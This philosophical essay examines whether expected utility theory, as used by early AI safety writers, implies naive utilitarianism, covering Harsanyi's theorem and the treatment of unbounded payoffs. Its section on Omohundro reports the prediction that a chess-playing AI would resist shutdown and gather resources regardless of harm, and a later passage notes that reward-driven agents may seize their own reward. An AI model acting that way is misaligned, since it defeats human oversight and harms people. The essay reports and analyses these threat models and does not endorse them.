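# Expected Utility in Early AI Safety Arguments: Whether It Reduces to Naive Utilitarianism, and Where It Fails

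## Expected utility and how early AI safety writers used it

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when results are uncertain. The chooser multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of this rule in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern foundation in 1947. Between about 2000 and 2014, writers on AI safety (the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) relied heavily on it. They used it to forecast the behaviour of powerful machines, to define an ideally intelligent agent, and to argue that people should work on preventing human extinction. Critics reply that the rule leads to absurd conclusions when payoffs have no upper limit.

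### The rule and the theorem behind it

The parts of the rule are easiest to see in a small example from Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), a blog post by one of the first people to write about AI safety as a subject of its own. Someone's sister has pneumonia, and the choice is whether to give her penicillin. There are two outcomes, i.e. two ways things may turn out: she lives or she dies. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how desirable it is, here 1 for living and 0 for dying. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

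EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so giving it is the better choice under the rule. Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions. Yudkowsky compares the two to wind speed and temperature, which are different things even though both are expressed as numbers.

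With only two outcomes, the rule amounts to picking the likelier cure, but when there are more, the size of the utilities also matters. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, describe a donor who must choose between a charity that will certainly save one patient and a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If utility is simply the number of lives saved, the certain rescue has an expected utility of 1 and the long shot has 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The rule then favours the long shot, although it will probably save nobody. This result depends on an extra assumption that the rule does not require, linear utility, which means that utility rises in strict proportion to the number of lives saved. If saving nobody has utility 0 and the donor gives saving 1,000 lives less than 100 times the utility of saving one, the same rule favours the certain rescue.

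Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason to combine values and probabilities by multiplying and adding, rather than in some other way. They started only from an agent's preferences between prospects, without assuming utilities. A prospect, also called a gamble or lottery, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They laid down four axioms for these preferences. Completeness means that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Continuity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C, so no outcome is so terrible that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. Independence means that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers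 a coin flip between A and C to a flip of the same coin between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.

Any agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function, and any agent who maximises such an expectation satisfies the axioms. For a finite set of outcomes, the proof is short and shows how to build the function. The best outcome is assigned utility 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, the agent finds every outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Suppose the prizes are a holiday, a dinner and nothing, and the agent finds the dinner exactly as good as a 30% chance of the holiday. The dinner then has utility 0.3. Suppose also that a ticket gives a 20% chance of the holiday, a 50% chance of the dinner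 and a 30% chance of nothing. By independence, the agent can replace the dinner with its equivalent gamble, which turns the ticket into a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 35% chance of the holiday. The agent therefore prefers the ticket to the dinner, and 0.35 is the ticket's expected utility. Gambles with infinitely many outcomes need a separate treatment.

The numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Any other pair would do, provided the best outcome gets the larger number, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. The theorem therefore determines a utility function except for its scale and zero point. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a later Arbital essay by Yudkowsky, argues that it is meaningless to ask how much utility a person has scored by the end of a life, since adding a million to the total would change none of their choices. Utility in this sense, called decision-theoretic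 utility, is a number assigned to each outcome so that an agent's preferences between gambles follow expected utility. It need not measure anyone's welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation it makes sense to calculate.

Expected utility theory allows ordinary caution about money. Someone with $1,000 in savings may well refuse to stake all of it on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. The refusal breaks no axiom, because the theory averages utilities, not dollars. Suppose this person's utility is the square root of wealth in dollars, so that each further dollar adds a little less than the one before. Keeping the savings has a utility of √1,000, or about 31.6, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × √10,000 = 20, so refusing is the better choice under the theory. Bernoulli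 had already explained caution with a curve of this kind, but the axioms don't require any particular shape. Utility may rise in a straight line, rise forever at a decreasing rate, or level off below some ceiling. Utility is bounded if there are fixed limits on how good and how bad any outcome can be; otherwise it is unbounded.

### A prediction about advanced AI

On 3 March 2008, Steve Omohundro told a workshop at the AGI-08 conference in Memphis that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on one particular architecture, whatever techniques its designers had used. The published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), starts with a system that has a modest goal, such as winning at chess. It will do better if it improves its own software. Before it does so, it has to establish what its goals are, because a careless change could make all its future actions work against them.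 It also needs a way to weigh conflicting goals, such as playing chess now or playing checkers, and a utility function provides one.

Omohundro then appeals to a version of the expected utility theorem that also covers the agent's own probability estimates, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken as given. Under this theorem, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, or else it can be exploited, meaning it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, using up time and fuel without improving its position. Markets and natural selection also push people and animals away from such patterns, but only where a competitor is already taking advantage of them. On Omohundro's account, a self-improving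 AI would search itself for every possible vulnerability and remove each one unless doing so took too many resources. The limit of that process is a rational economic agent. Omohundro concludes from this that a chess robot would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off, and would acquire resources without caring whom it hurt.

Yudkowsky's 2007 post was more guarded and offered the formula as a simple sketch, useless for making real decisions efficiently. The Arbital essay applies it more directly to advanced AI. It concedes that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but argues that a machine much more capable than its human observers might make only mistakes they cannot detect, so to them it would appear to have consistent preferences.

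The essay explains "as if" through a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about the number of lives saved. The administrator pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. No single price per life fits both decisions, and swapping one purchase for the other would save two more people and leave $900,000 over. If no such swap is available, an observer can describe the spending by one consistent price, apart from complications with items too large for the remaining budget. This holds even if the administrator has never thought of a price and would find the idea repugnant. Similarly, the prediction about AI concerns what a machine does, and the machine need not contain an explicit utility function. Critics dispute whether the theorem can support this prediction. *AI prediction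 case study 5* objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser, and Bales (2023) takes up the same question in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*

### A blueprint for an ideal agent

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter used the expected utility rule to define intelligence, proposing that most if not all of its known facets come down to maximising some utility function. If an agent knows the probability of everything its actions might lead to, the rule determines what it should do. Real agents don't know these probabilities, so Hutter supplied a universal set of starting probabilities, which Ray Solomonoff had devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences.

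The Solomonoff prior is a probability assignment that gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and more weight to those with shorter programs. If a general-purpose computer reads its program from a series of fair coin flips, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, the chance that the flips spell out a particular program of n bits is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is that program's weight. The probability of a sequence of data is the sum of the weights of all the programs whose output begins with that sequence.

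Suppose a 10-bit program prints 1 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 1 a thousand times and then 0 forever. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. After twenty 1s, both programs still fit the data, and the prior favours the shorter one by 1,024 to 1. If the 1,001st digit is 0, the data rule out the shorter program. A program's weight depends only on its length, so a hypothesis about an enormous world can still get a fairly high weight if a short program generates that world. Solomonoff proved that predictions from this prior converge on the true probabilities if those probabilities are computable.

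AIXI, which Hutter describes at greater length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), is the expected utility rule with the Solomonoff prior in place of the unknown probabilities. In each cycle, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its utility is the sum of the rewards up to some final cycle. To choose an action, AIXI considers every program that might be generating its environment and discards those that conflict with its history. For each policy, it calculates the total future reward the policy would earn under each remaining program, multiplies that reward by the program's weight, and adds up the results. It then takes the next action of the policy with the highest sum and repeats the calculation in the following cycle.

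AIXI is incomputable, and even Hutter's reduced version, which competes only with agents of limited length l and computation time t, needs time of the order of t × 2ˡ. AIXI is also not certain to succeed in every environment. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action permanently determines whether the agent is rewarded in every later cycle or never, and an agent that does not know in advance which action is which cannot do well in both possible worlds. Hutter nevertheless expected AIXI to be optimal in a universal sense, and regarded it as a mathematical definition of the problem that AI research has to solve.

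AIXI differs from the machines in the predictions in two ways. First, it pursues a reward signal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* excludes such agents because they may seize control of their own reward, and instead assumes a future AI with a utility function over states of affairs. Second, AIXI's utility is bounded. Hutter stipulates that every reward lies between zero and a fixed maximum and that the agent's lifetime is finite, partly to ensure that the expected values exist. AIXI's utility therefore cannot exceed the number of cycles times the maximum reward, whereas Yudkowsky's 2007 sketch lets a utility be any real number.

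### Advice on where to spend effort

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, applied expected utility to choices made by people. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) asks how much priority society should give to existential risks, which are risks that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or lose most of its potential for good. He names advanced machine intelligence as one of several possible sources of such risk.

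Bostrom notes that one could measure the seriousness of a risk with a utility function representing a particular agent's preferences, which would suit an adviser to that agent. He instead uses an ethical valuation of outcomes. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. On these assumptions, the loss in an existential catastrophe includes all the lives that would otherwise have followed. Bostrom's estimates of their number are so large that even a tiny reduction in the probability of catastrophe has enormous expected value.

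Bostrom therefore proposes a practical rule, maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An agent who assigned a utility of 1 to every OK outcome and 0 to every catastrophe would follow the same rule by maximising expected utility. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb for impersonal moral action and adds that there are moral ends other than preventing catastrophe.

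Bostrom's advice assumes that two lives have twice the value of one, which brings it close to total utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains a greater sum of welfare. Critics go further and object to expected utility in general. They argue that with unbounded payoffs the rule reduces to naive utilitarianism, in which a person chooses each act by directly estimating total welfare, without rules, constraints or any allowance for error. They add that tiny probabilities of vast payoffs then decide every choice. This is an ethical objection to Bostrom's advice, because it gives people a reason not to do what the rule recommends. For AIXI, it raises the mathematical question of whether the formula still picks out a best action when rewards have no limit. Omohundro's forecast is different, since a machine might follow a rule even if the consequences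 were absurd, and the absurdity would then be part of the danger.

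## Whether expected utility theory implies utilitarianism

Expected utility theory and utilitarianism have different subjects. One is about how a single agent's choices fit together, and the other is about which outcomes are good for everybody. An argument from expected utility theory to utilitarianism needs four premises:

1. A rational agent maximises the expectation of some utility function.
2. That function depends only on welfare, i.e. on how well lives go for those who live them.
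3. Everyone's welfare counts equally, and the agent adds it up.
4. The sum grows without limit as the number of people grows.

Anyone who accepts all four will maximise expected total welfare, with no limit on how good an outcome can be. Whether they should also calculate that total directly before each act is a separate question. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms support only the claim that a rational agent maximises the expectation of something. They restrict how preferences between gambles fit together, and an agent can satisfy them whatever it cares about.

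### Maximisers that are not utilitarians

An egoist's utility might be the number of comfortable years she has left. She would then prefer a 50% chance of 30 such years, and otherwise none, to a guaranteed 10, because the gamble has an expected utility of 15. If the gamble would also bankrupt a thousand strangers, her calculation would stay the same, since the strangers do not appear in her utility function. She may be wicked, but her preferences satisfy all four axioms and are not circular, unlike those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago.

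The paperclip maximiser, a stock example in AI safety, is an imaginary machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence. It prefers a 1% chance of a million paperclips to a guaranteed 9,000, since the gamble has an expected utility of 10,000. The calculation doesn't include anyone's welfare. But because the machine's utility has no upper limit, tiny chances of vast payoffs could dominate its choices as easily as they could a utilitarian's, so this problem can arise without any utilitarian premise.

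An agent can also care about keeping its word, provided that the description of each outcome includes what the agent did to bring it about. Suppose a woman's utility is 100 if she keeps a promise to drive a friend to hospital, plus 1 for every stranger she helps. If breaking the promise would let her help 60 strangers, she keeps it, because 100 is more than 60. If her car is unreliable and has only a 50% chance of getting the friend there, the drive has an expected utility of 50, so she helps the strangers instead. A total utilitarian would consider only how much welfare the friend and the strangers stood to gain, and would give the promise itself no weight.

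The continuity axiom rules out an agent who would refuse even the slightest risk of breaking a promise, however large the gain. Otherwise, the axioms allow almost any preferences. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* points out that an agent would satisfy conditions such as transitivity and independence if its "preferences" were just its expectations of monetary gain. Wedgwood calls this interpretation silly, because such an agent would never insure its house for more than the expected payout, and concludes that defenders of the theory need a better account of what preferences are. This permissiveness is a serious problem for the reduction to utilitarianism, because the axioms cannot single out total welfare as the thing to maximise if preferences for money, paperclips or kept promises can also satisfy them.

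### Two meanings of "utility"

Expected utility theory and utilitarianism use the word "utility" in different senses. In expected utility theory, it means decision-theoretic utility, a number that encodes one agent's preferences between gambles. In utilitarianism, it means welfare, which Jeremy Bentham and his followers identified with happiness. It is therefore a mistake to infer that rational agents are utilitarians just because rational agents maximise expected utility and utilitarians want people to maximise utility.

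A person's decision-theoretic utility and her welfare can move in opposite directions. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger, knowing how it will affect her, assigns higher utility to donating than to keeping the kidney because she prefers to donate. Her welfare may well fall. If her utility function measured her welfare, she would have made no sacrifice, and no one with consistent preferences could ever make one.

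Decision-theoretic utility and utilitarian welfare also differ in who has them and in whether they can be compared between people. Only an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences has a decision-theoretic utility function, and most real people probably don't have one. Utilitarians, however, attribute welfare to adults with inconsistent preferences and to infants. They also need to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Decision-theoretic utility functions don't allow this because their scale and zero point are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to ask whether one agent's 5 is more than another agent's 3.

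A utilitarian facing uncertainty uses both notions of utility, taking the sum of everyone's welfare as a utility function and maximising its expectation. Such a utilitarian is therefore one kind of expected utility maximiser, and an egoist and a paperclip-making machine are others.

Philosophers disagree about what decision-theoretic utility represents. Some treat it as a convenient description of an agent's preference ranking. Others, as Wedgwood explains, think it measures a real fact about the agent's mind, the strength of its preferences. Even on this second view, utility doesn't measure how good an outcome is for anyone. Wedgwood would replace utility in the expected utility formula with a kind of objective goodness. That brings decision theory closer to ethics, but getting from there to utilitarianism would still require showing that goodness is nothing but total welfare.

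### Harsanyi's theorem

The best attempt to get from expected utility theory to utilitarianism is the economist John Harsanyi's, published in 1955. He derived the claim that welfare should be added up from assumptions that do not involve summing. Earlier utilitarians had mostly taken this claim for granted. Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone affected, but, as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), he did not try to justify summing in particular.

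Harsanyi's aggregation theorem concerns a fixed, finite group of people, the same whatever anyone chooses. For each person, one ranking orders prospects by how good they are for that person, and a moral ranking orders them by how good they are overall. (Harsanyi wrote of preferences, but many later authors follow the philosopher John Broome and write of goodness.) The theorem assumes that all of these rankings satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes ex ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means that prospects are compared while their results are still uncertain.

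From these assumptions it follows that the moral ranking maximises the expectation of a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

moral utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's decision-theoretic utility, w₁ is a positive weight, and so on for all n people.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the result for two people, Ann and Bob, who are sharing fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.8 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. On the moral scale, two bananas have utility 1 and two coconuts have utility 0. The task is to find the moral utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

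In a shared coin flip, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In a split flip, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Under either flip, Ann has a 50% chance of her apple and Bob has a 50% chance of his strawberry, so the flips are equally good for each of them and, by ex ante Pareto, equally good overall. The shared flip is worth half the moral utility of the apple and strawberry together, and the split flip is worth half the moral utility of the apple alone plus half that of the strawberry alone. The value of the two together is therefore the sum of their separate values.

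We still need to find the separate values. For Ann, an apple is as good as an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, ex ante Pareto implies that the apple and the gamble are equally good overall, so giving Ann an apple is worth 0.8 times as much as giving her a banana. Suppose a banana for Ann alone has a moral utility of 0.6 and a banana for Bob alone has 0.4; these numbers are the weights. Ann's apple then contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and Bob's strawberry contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, for a total of 0.68.

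The theorem excludes the view that an outcome should be judged only by the welfare of whoever is worst off, even though that view treats everyone impartially. Suppose people who hold this view must choose between a certain utility of 0.4 for each of two people and a coin flip that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. They choose the certain option, because the flip always leaves one person with 0. Their choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, but the flip gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so they have chosen the prospect that is worse for both.

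The same reasoning supports the donor's assumption, in Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's example, that utility is proportional to the number of lives saved. Suppose the charity that is certain to save one patient picks that patient at random from the same 1,000 whom the other charity has a 1% chance of saving. Each patient then has a 0.1% chance of being saved by the first charity and a 1% chance of being saved by the second, so a donor who prefers the first goes against the interests of all 1,000. For a fixed group of people, this is a good argument for making utility proportional to lives saved, and it doesn't assume from the start that lives should be added up.

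### Doubts about the assumptions

Karnofsky (2022), in *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, considers the theorem's reasoning beyond doubt but its assumptions debatable. Greaves mentions several difficulties with ex ante Pareto, one of which is that people may agree on a prospect only because some of them have their facts wrong. Suppose two litigants each believe they have an 80% chance of winning all of a disputed estate, worth 1 to either of them, and could instead settle for 0.6 each. Both prefer the trial, by 0.8 to 0.6. Their estimates cannot both be right, and it is hard to see why a moral observer should defer to this kind of unanimity. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that everyone assigns the same probabilities, which real populations don't do.

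Fairness raises a doubt about the axioms themselves, at least when they apply to the moral ranking. The doubt came up when *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, brought the theorem into AI safety. The post concerns coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. According to the post, the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Otherwise, it may do something they all consider worse than an available alternative.

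A commenter objected by describing two agents, one with utility 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and the other with utility 1 if 90% becomes staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A coin flip between paperclips and staples gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer it to fighting. Giving the universe to one agent leaves the other worse off than fighting would. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than fighting would therefore has to prefer the coin flip to both of its outcomes. No expected utility maximiser can do so, because a gamble's expected utility is never higher than that of its best outcome.

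The commenters discussed Yudkowsky's suggestion that a coin flip should decide which utility function the AI gets. The resulting AI would be consistent, but, as the objector replied, it would not embody the two agents' joint preferences. The case also shows that the theorem has little to do with welfare, since it applies equally well to desires for paperclips and staples and to anything that makes a life go well.

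### The problem of weights

Suppose option A gives one person a utility of 1 and another person 0, while option B gives them 0 and 0.6. A has the higher total. But the scale of each person's utility function is arbitrary, so we can double all of the second person's utilities without changing their preferences. B's total is then 1.2 while A's is still 1, so B has the higher total. The two people's preferences don't determine which scale to use.

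Harsanyi's assumptions guarantee only that some set of positive weights fits the moral ranking. A morality that counted a nobleman's interests a thousand times as heavily as a servant's would satisfy all of them. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that the theorem by itself supports at most a weighted utilitarianism. This limitation is easy to overlook. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the theorem with a group of friends who score restaurants and go to the one with the highest total. A friend who really likes Chinese food might give it 10 points, and one who hates it −5. The procedure seems fair because the friends appear to share a scale, which the theorem doesn't provide.

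One way to fix the weights is to rescale everyone's utility so that each person's best possible outcome has utility 1 and the worst has 0. If A and B are the only possible outcomes, B becomes (0, 1) and ties with A. But this rule gives someone with very little at stake as much weight as someone whose life depends on the choice.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead add a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. If Ann is at a low level and Bob at a high one, swapping them gives an equally good outcome, so the rise in Ann's utility must exactly match the fall in Bob's. The same holds for any pair of levels, so Ann's and Bob's utilities at the same level can differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect any comparison. It follows that people count equally, but only for those who already believe that people's welfare levels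 can be compared.

Harsanyi believed that people compare utility between individuals all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which friend would enjoy it most. Utilitarianism requires only comparisons of gains and losses like this one, not judgements about who is better off overall. Harsanyi thought that the same psychological laws determine how everyone's satisfactions depend on their circumstances and character, so a judgement about someone else's enjoyment can be meaningful even if it is mistaken. He admitted that some comparisons may be impossible, such as those involving how much pleasure admirers of very esoteric abstract art really get from it.

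In a separate argument, he imagined an impartial observer choosing between societies with an equal chance of being anyone in them. The observer still has to judge how being Ann with an apple compares with being Bob with a strawberry, so the argument relies on the same comparisons between people.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

Even with a common scale, the theorem may not be about welfare. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and Weymark set it out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). If one outcome is better for Ann than another, both her welfare and her decision-theoretic utility are higher in it. The two measures therefore rank outcomes in the same order, but Harsanyi's assumptions don't ensure that equal differences in one correspond to equal differences in the other.

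Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a case in which each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities sum to √5 + √5, or about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the sum is √10 + 0, or about 3.2. Total welfare is 10 in both outcomes, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them, but a moral ranking based on the sum of utilities favours the equal one. This ranking satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions. It is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when the person who receives it is worse off.

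The same square root also describes an attitude to risk. A person with this utility function is better off with 5 units for certain than with an even chance of 10 or nothing. The paper presents this link between risk and inequality as a large part of the theorem's significance, because whatever caution is appropriate in gambling with one's own welfare is also appropriate in distributing welfare among people. Utilitarianism proper adds the assumption that no caution is appropriate, so that a prospect is exactly as good for a person as the welfare it gives on average. Broome named this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis. It implies that an even chance of doubling one's welfare or losing all of it is as good as keeping what one has, and Broome considers it implausible at first sight.

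Harsanyi never really answered Sen's objection. Sen held that people have an introspective notion of how large a welfare gain is, independent of gambles. In a reply that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi protested that Sen would let policymakers use decision-theoretic utility to represent each person's interests but forbid them to call it welfare, describing this as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to respond.

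Harsanyi's later defenders question whether welfare has definite quantities independent of decision theory. Broome accepts that people can tell which of two lives goes better, but doubts that they have a clear idea of how much better. He thinks we may use Bernoulli's hypothesis to define amounts of welfare. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple, then by definition the step from coconut to apple is as large as the step from apple to banana.

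Greaves compares the situation to a team moving cubic packages, who can all see that one package is bigger than another. If somebody calls it "twice as big", the phrase might mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and the statement has no definite truth value until the team chooses a meaning. She tentatively concludes that "welfare", as the early utilitarians used it, was indeterminate in the same way. On this view, Harsanyi's definition made the term precise without contradicting what people already meant, and there was no further fact for Sen and Weymark to demand.

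This defence works only if there is no better way to measure welfare, and several alternatives exist. Health economists ask how many years in one state of health are as good as a single year in another. A hedonist could count the smallest noticeable increases in pleasure between two states. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find that nearly every such method rests on an assumption. Comparing years, for example, requires assuming that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. If one of these methods gives the correct measure, the critics are right that Bernoulli's hypothesis is a substantial claim and might be false.

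The dispute continues. Mongin (1994) proved a related theorem in a different framework and argued that it answered at least one of Sen's major objections. Greaves rejects that approach because it assumes a definite quantity of welfare independent of gambles, and she denies that such a quantity exists. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but did not find the proposal convincing as a normative argument.

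Whoever is right, the reduction needs Bernoulli's hypothesis in addition to the axioms, either as a claim about welfare that must be defended, as the critics hold, or as a definition, as Broome and Greaves hold. Adopting the definition also achieves less than the name "utilitarianism" suggests. The person who took the square root of welfare and a person who relabels that square root as welfare rank every prospect in the same order, and differ only in how they describe what they are doing.

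### Changing the number of people

Harsanyi's theorem only compares outcomes that contain the same people, so none of this bears on the premise that the sum grows without limit as the number of people grows. Harsanyi observed that maximising total utility and maximising average utility are equivalent for a constant population, but lead to different judgements of population policies. Ten people with a welfare of 5 each have a total of 50, and twenty people with a welfare of 3 each have a total of 60. The larger population is therefore better by total welfare and worse by average welfare, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

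Harsanyi's theorem also does not produce unbounded utility by itself. If each person's utility lies between 0 and 1, the equally weighted sum for eight billion people cannot exceed eight billion. The sum is unbounded only if a single life can be good without limit, or if the number of lives can grow without limit and each new one counts in full. Someone who thinks extra lives add less and less value could agree with Harsanyi about every fixed population and still have a bounded utility function. When prospects have infinitely many outcomes, an unbounded sum can also conflict with the kind of axioms from which the theorem starts.

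### What early AI safety writers added

Some people in the field knew these limits well. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* assumes a fixed population and warns that twice as much utility is not what readers would intuitively call twice as much goodness. Yudkowsky's own writing was looser. In January 2008, during a debate about whether to torture one person for 50 years or put dust specks in an immense number of people's eyes, Paul Gowder complained that Yudkowsky relied on utilitarian intuitions without arguing for them. Yudkowsky answered in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008) by listing seven things the word might mean.

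He accepted four of them: that one should weight harms by their probability, that two harms are worse than one, that two independent harms to different people are exactly twice as bad as one, and that a small enough risk of a great harm is better than a lesser harm that is certain. He did not accept that virtuous actions always correspond to maximising expected utility under some utility function, and he was unsure whether good consequences strictly determine what is right.

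Expected utility theory does not imply that two harms are exactly twice as bad as one. Yudkowsky writes that anyone who tries to violate "utilitarianism" runs into "paradoxes, contradictions, circular preferences", and he cites the theorems about consistent choice in support. This conflates the two meanings of utility. Circular preferences come from violating the axioms, and an agent can obey the axioms without counting each life equally. A person whose utility was the square root of the number of lives saved would value saving 50,000 people only about 3.2 times as much as saving 5,000, and their preferences would not be circular.

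Yudkowsky's other evidence comes from psychology. In one experiment, people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In another, they gave far more to save a single sick child than to save a group of eight that included the child, although the sum needed was the same. He infers that the brain fails to multiply. These results are good reasons to distrust untrained reactions to large numbers. They show that eight children should count for more than one, but not that they should count for exactly eight times as much.

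Yudkowsky gives a different argument for adding up the value of lives. He holds that the choice to save one life here does not depend on how many lives already exist on the other side of the planet or of the universe, and so "Three lives are one and one and one." If every life adds the same amount of value however many others there are, the total grows without limit as lives are added. This independence of lives is an ethical principle. Many people find it attractive, but one can reject it without being irrational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

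Yudkowsky did not hold that only welfare matters. He wrote that the value of music is more than happiness, and that he would rather have people compose it than machines without experience, so that somebody has the joy of composing. He called himself a utilitarian in cases where the stakes are overwhelmingly more important than his own feelings: "When lives are at stake, I shut up and multiply." For those cases, he had added two assumptions to expected utility maximization, but about lives instead of welfare: each life counts equally, and value grows without limit as more lives are saved.

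Bostrom made much the same additions and presented them as assumptions, chiefly that two similar lives have twice the value of one. Omohundro's chess robot and Hutter's AIXI need none of these assumptions, since neither aims at anyone's welfare. The premises that bring the rule of maximising expected utility close to total utilitarianism are therefore part of the advice Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave to people. Either of them could have dropped the claim that every life adds the same amount of value and still maximised expected utility.

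## What makes utilitarian reasoning naive

Total utilitarianism gives people a standard for judging actions, but they still need a procedure for deciding what to do. John Stuart Mill illustrated the difference in *Utilitarianism* (1861) with sailors, who depend on astronomy but go to sea with an almanac in which the calculations are already done. Mill thought familiar moral rules could serve people who want to promote happiness in much the same way.

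Naive utilitarianism uses the utilitarian standard of right action as a procedure for making decisions. A naive utilitarian estimates the total welfare each option would produce and acts on that estimate, even if doing so breaks rules or promises and however likely the estimate is to be wrong.

Suppose the treasurer of a charity could raise an extra $1 million by exaggerating its results to donors. She estimates that the money would save 200 lives and that the lie would probably never come out. A naive utilitarian would lie. A more careful one might agree that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare but still refuse. She might keep a general rule against deceiving donors, because charities that follow it do better in the long run. Or she might notice that a record year would also earn her a promotion, and trust her estimate less.

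Promises raise a further difficulty, which Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A motorist whose car has broken down in the desert offers a passing driver $100 for a lift into town, payable on arrival, and the driver can tell whether she means it. Parfit's motorist is selfish, but a naive utilitarian does no better. Once in town, she would not pay, because the $100 would do more good at a malaria charity. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert, but would give a lift to someone who simply keeps promises.

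These careful utilitarians all keep the original standard, but rule utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare, even when breaking one of them would do more good.

Critics of utilitarianism often accept that it need not be naive. One such critic, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, notes in the course slides *Introduction to ML Safety* that utilitarians may advise people to follow virtue ethics in everyday situations. Reliably maximising utility takes high intelligence, while people who try to be honest or kind get frequent feedback.

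### Allowing for one's own errors

Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to be naive. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to a person's preferences whether she forms them by calculation, habit or rule. They also allow foolish probabilities, so a treasurer can satisfy all of them while being absurdly confident that nobody will discover her lie.

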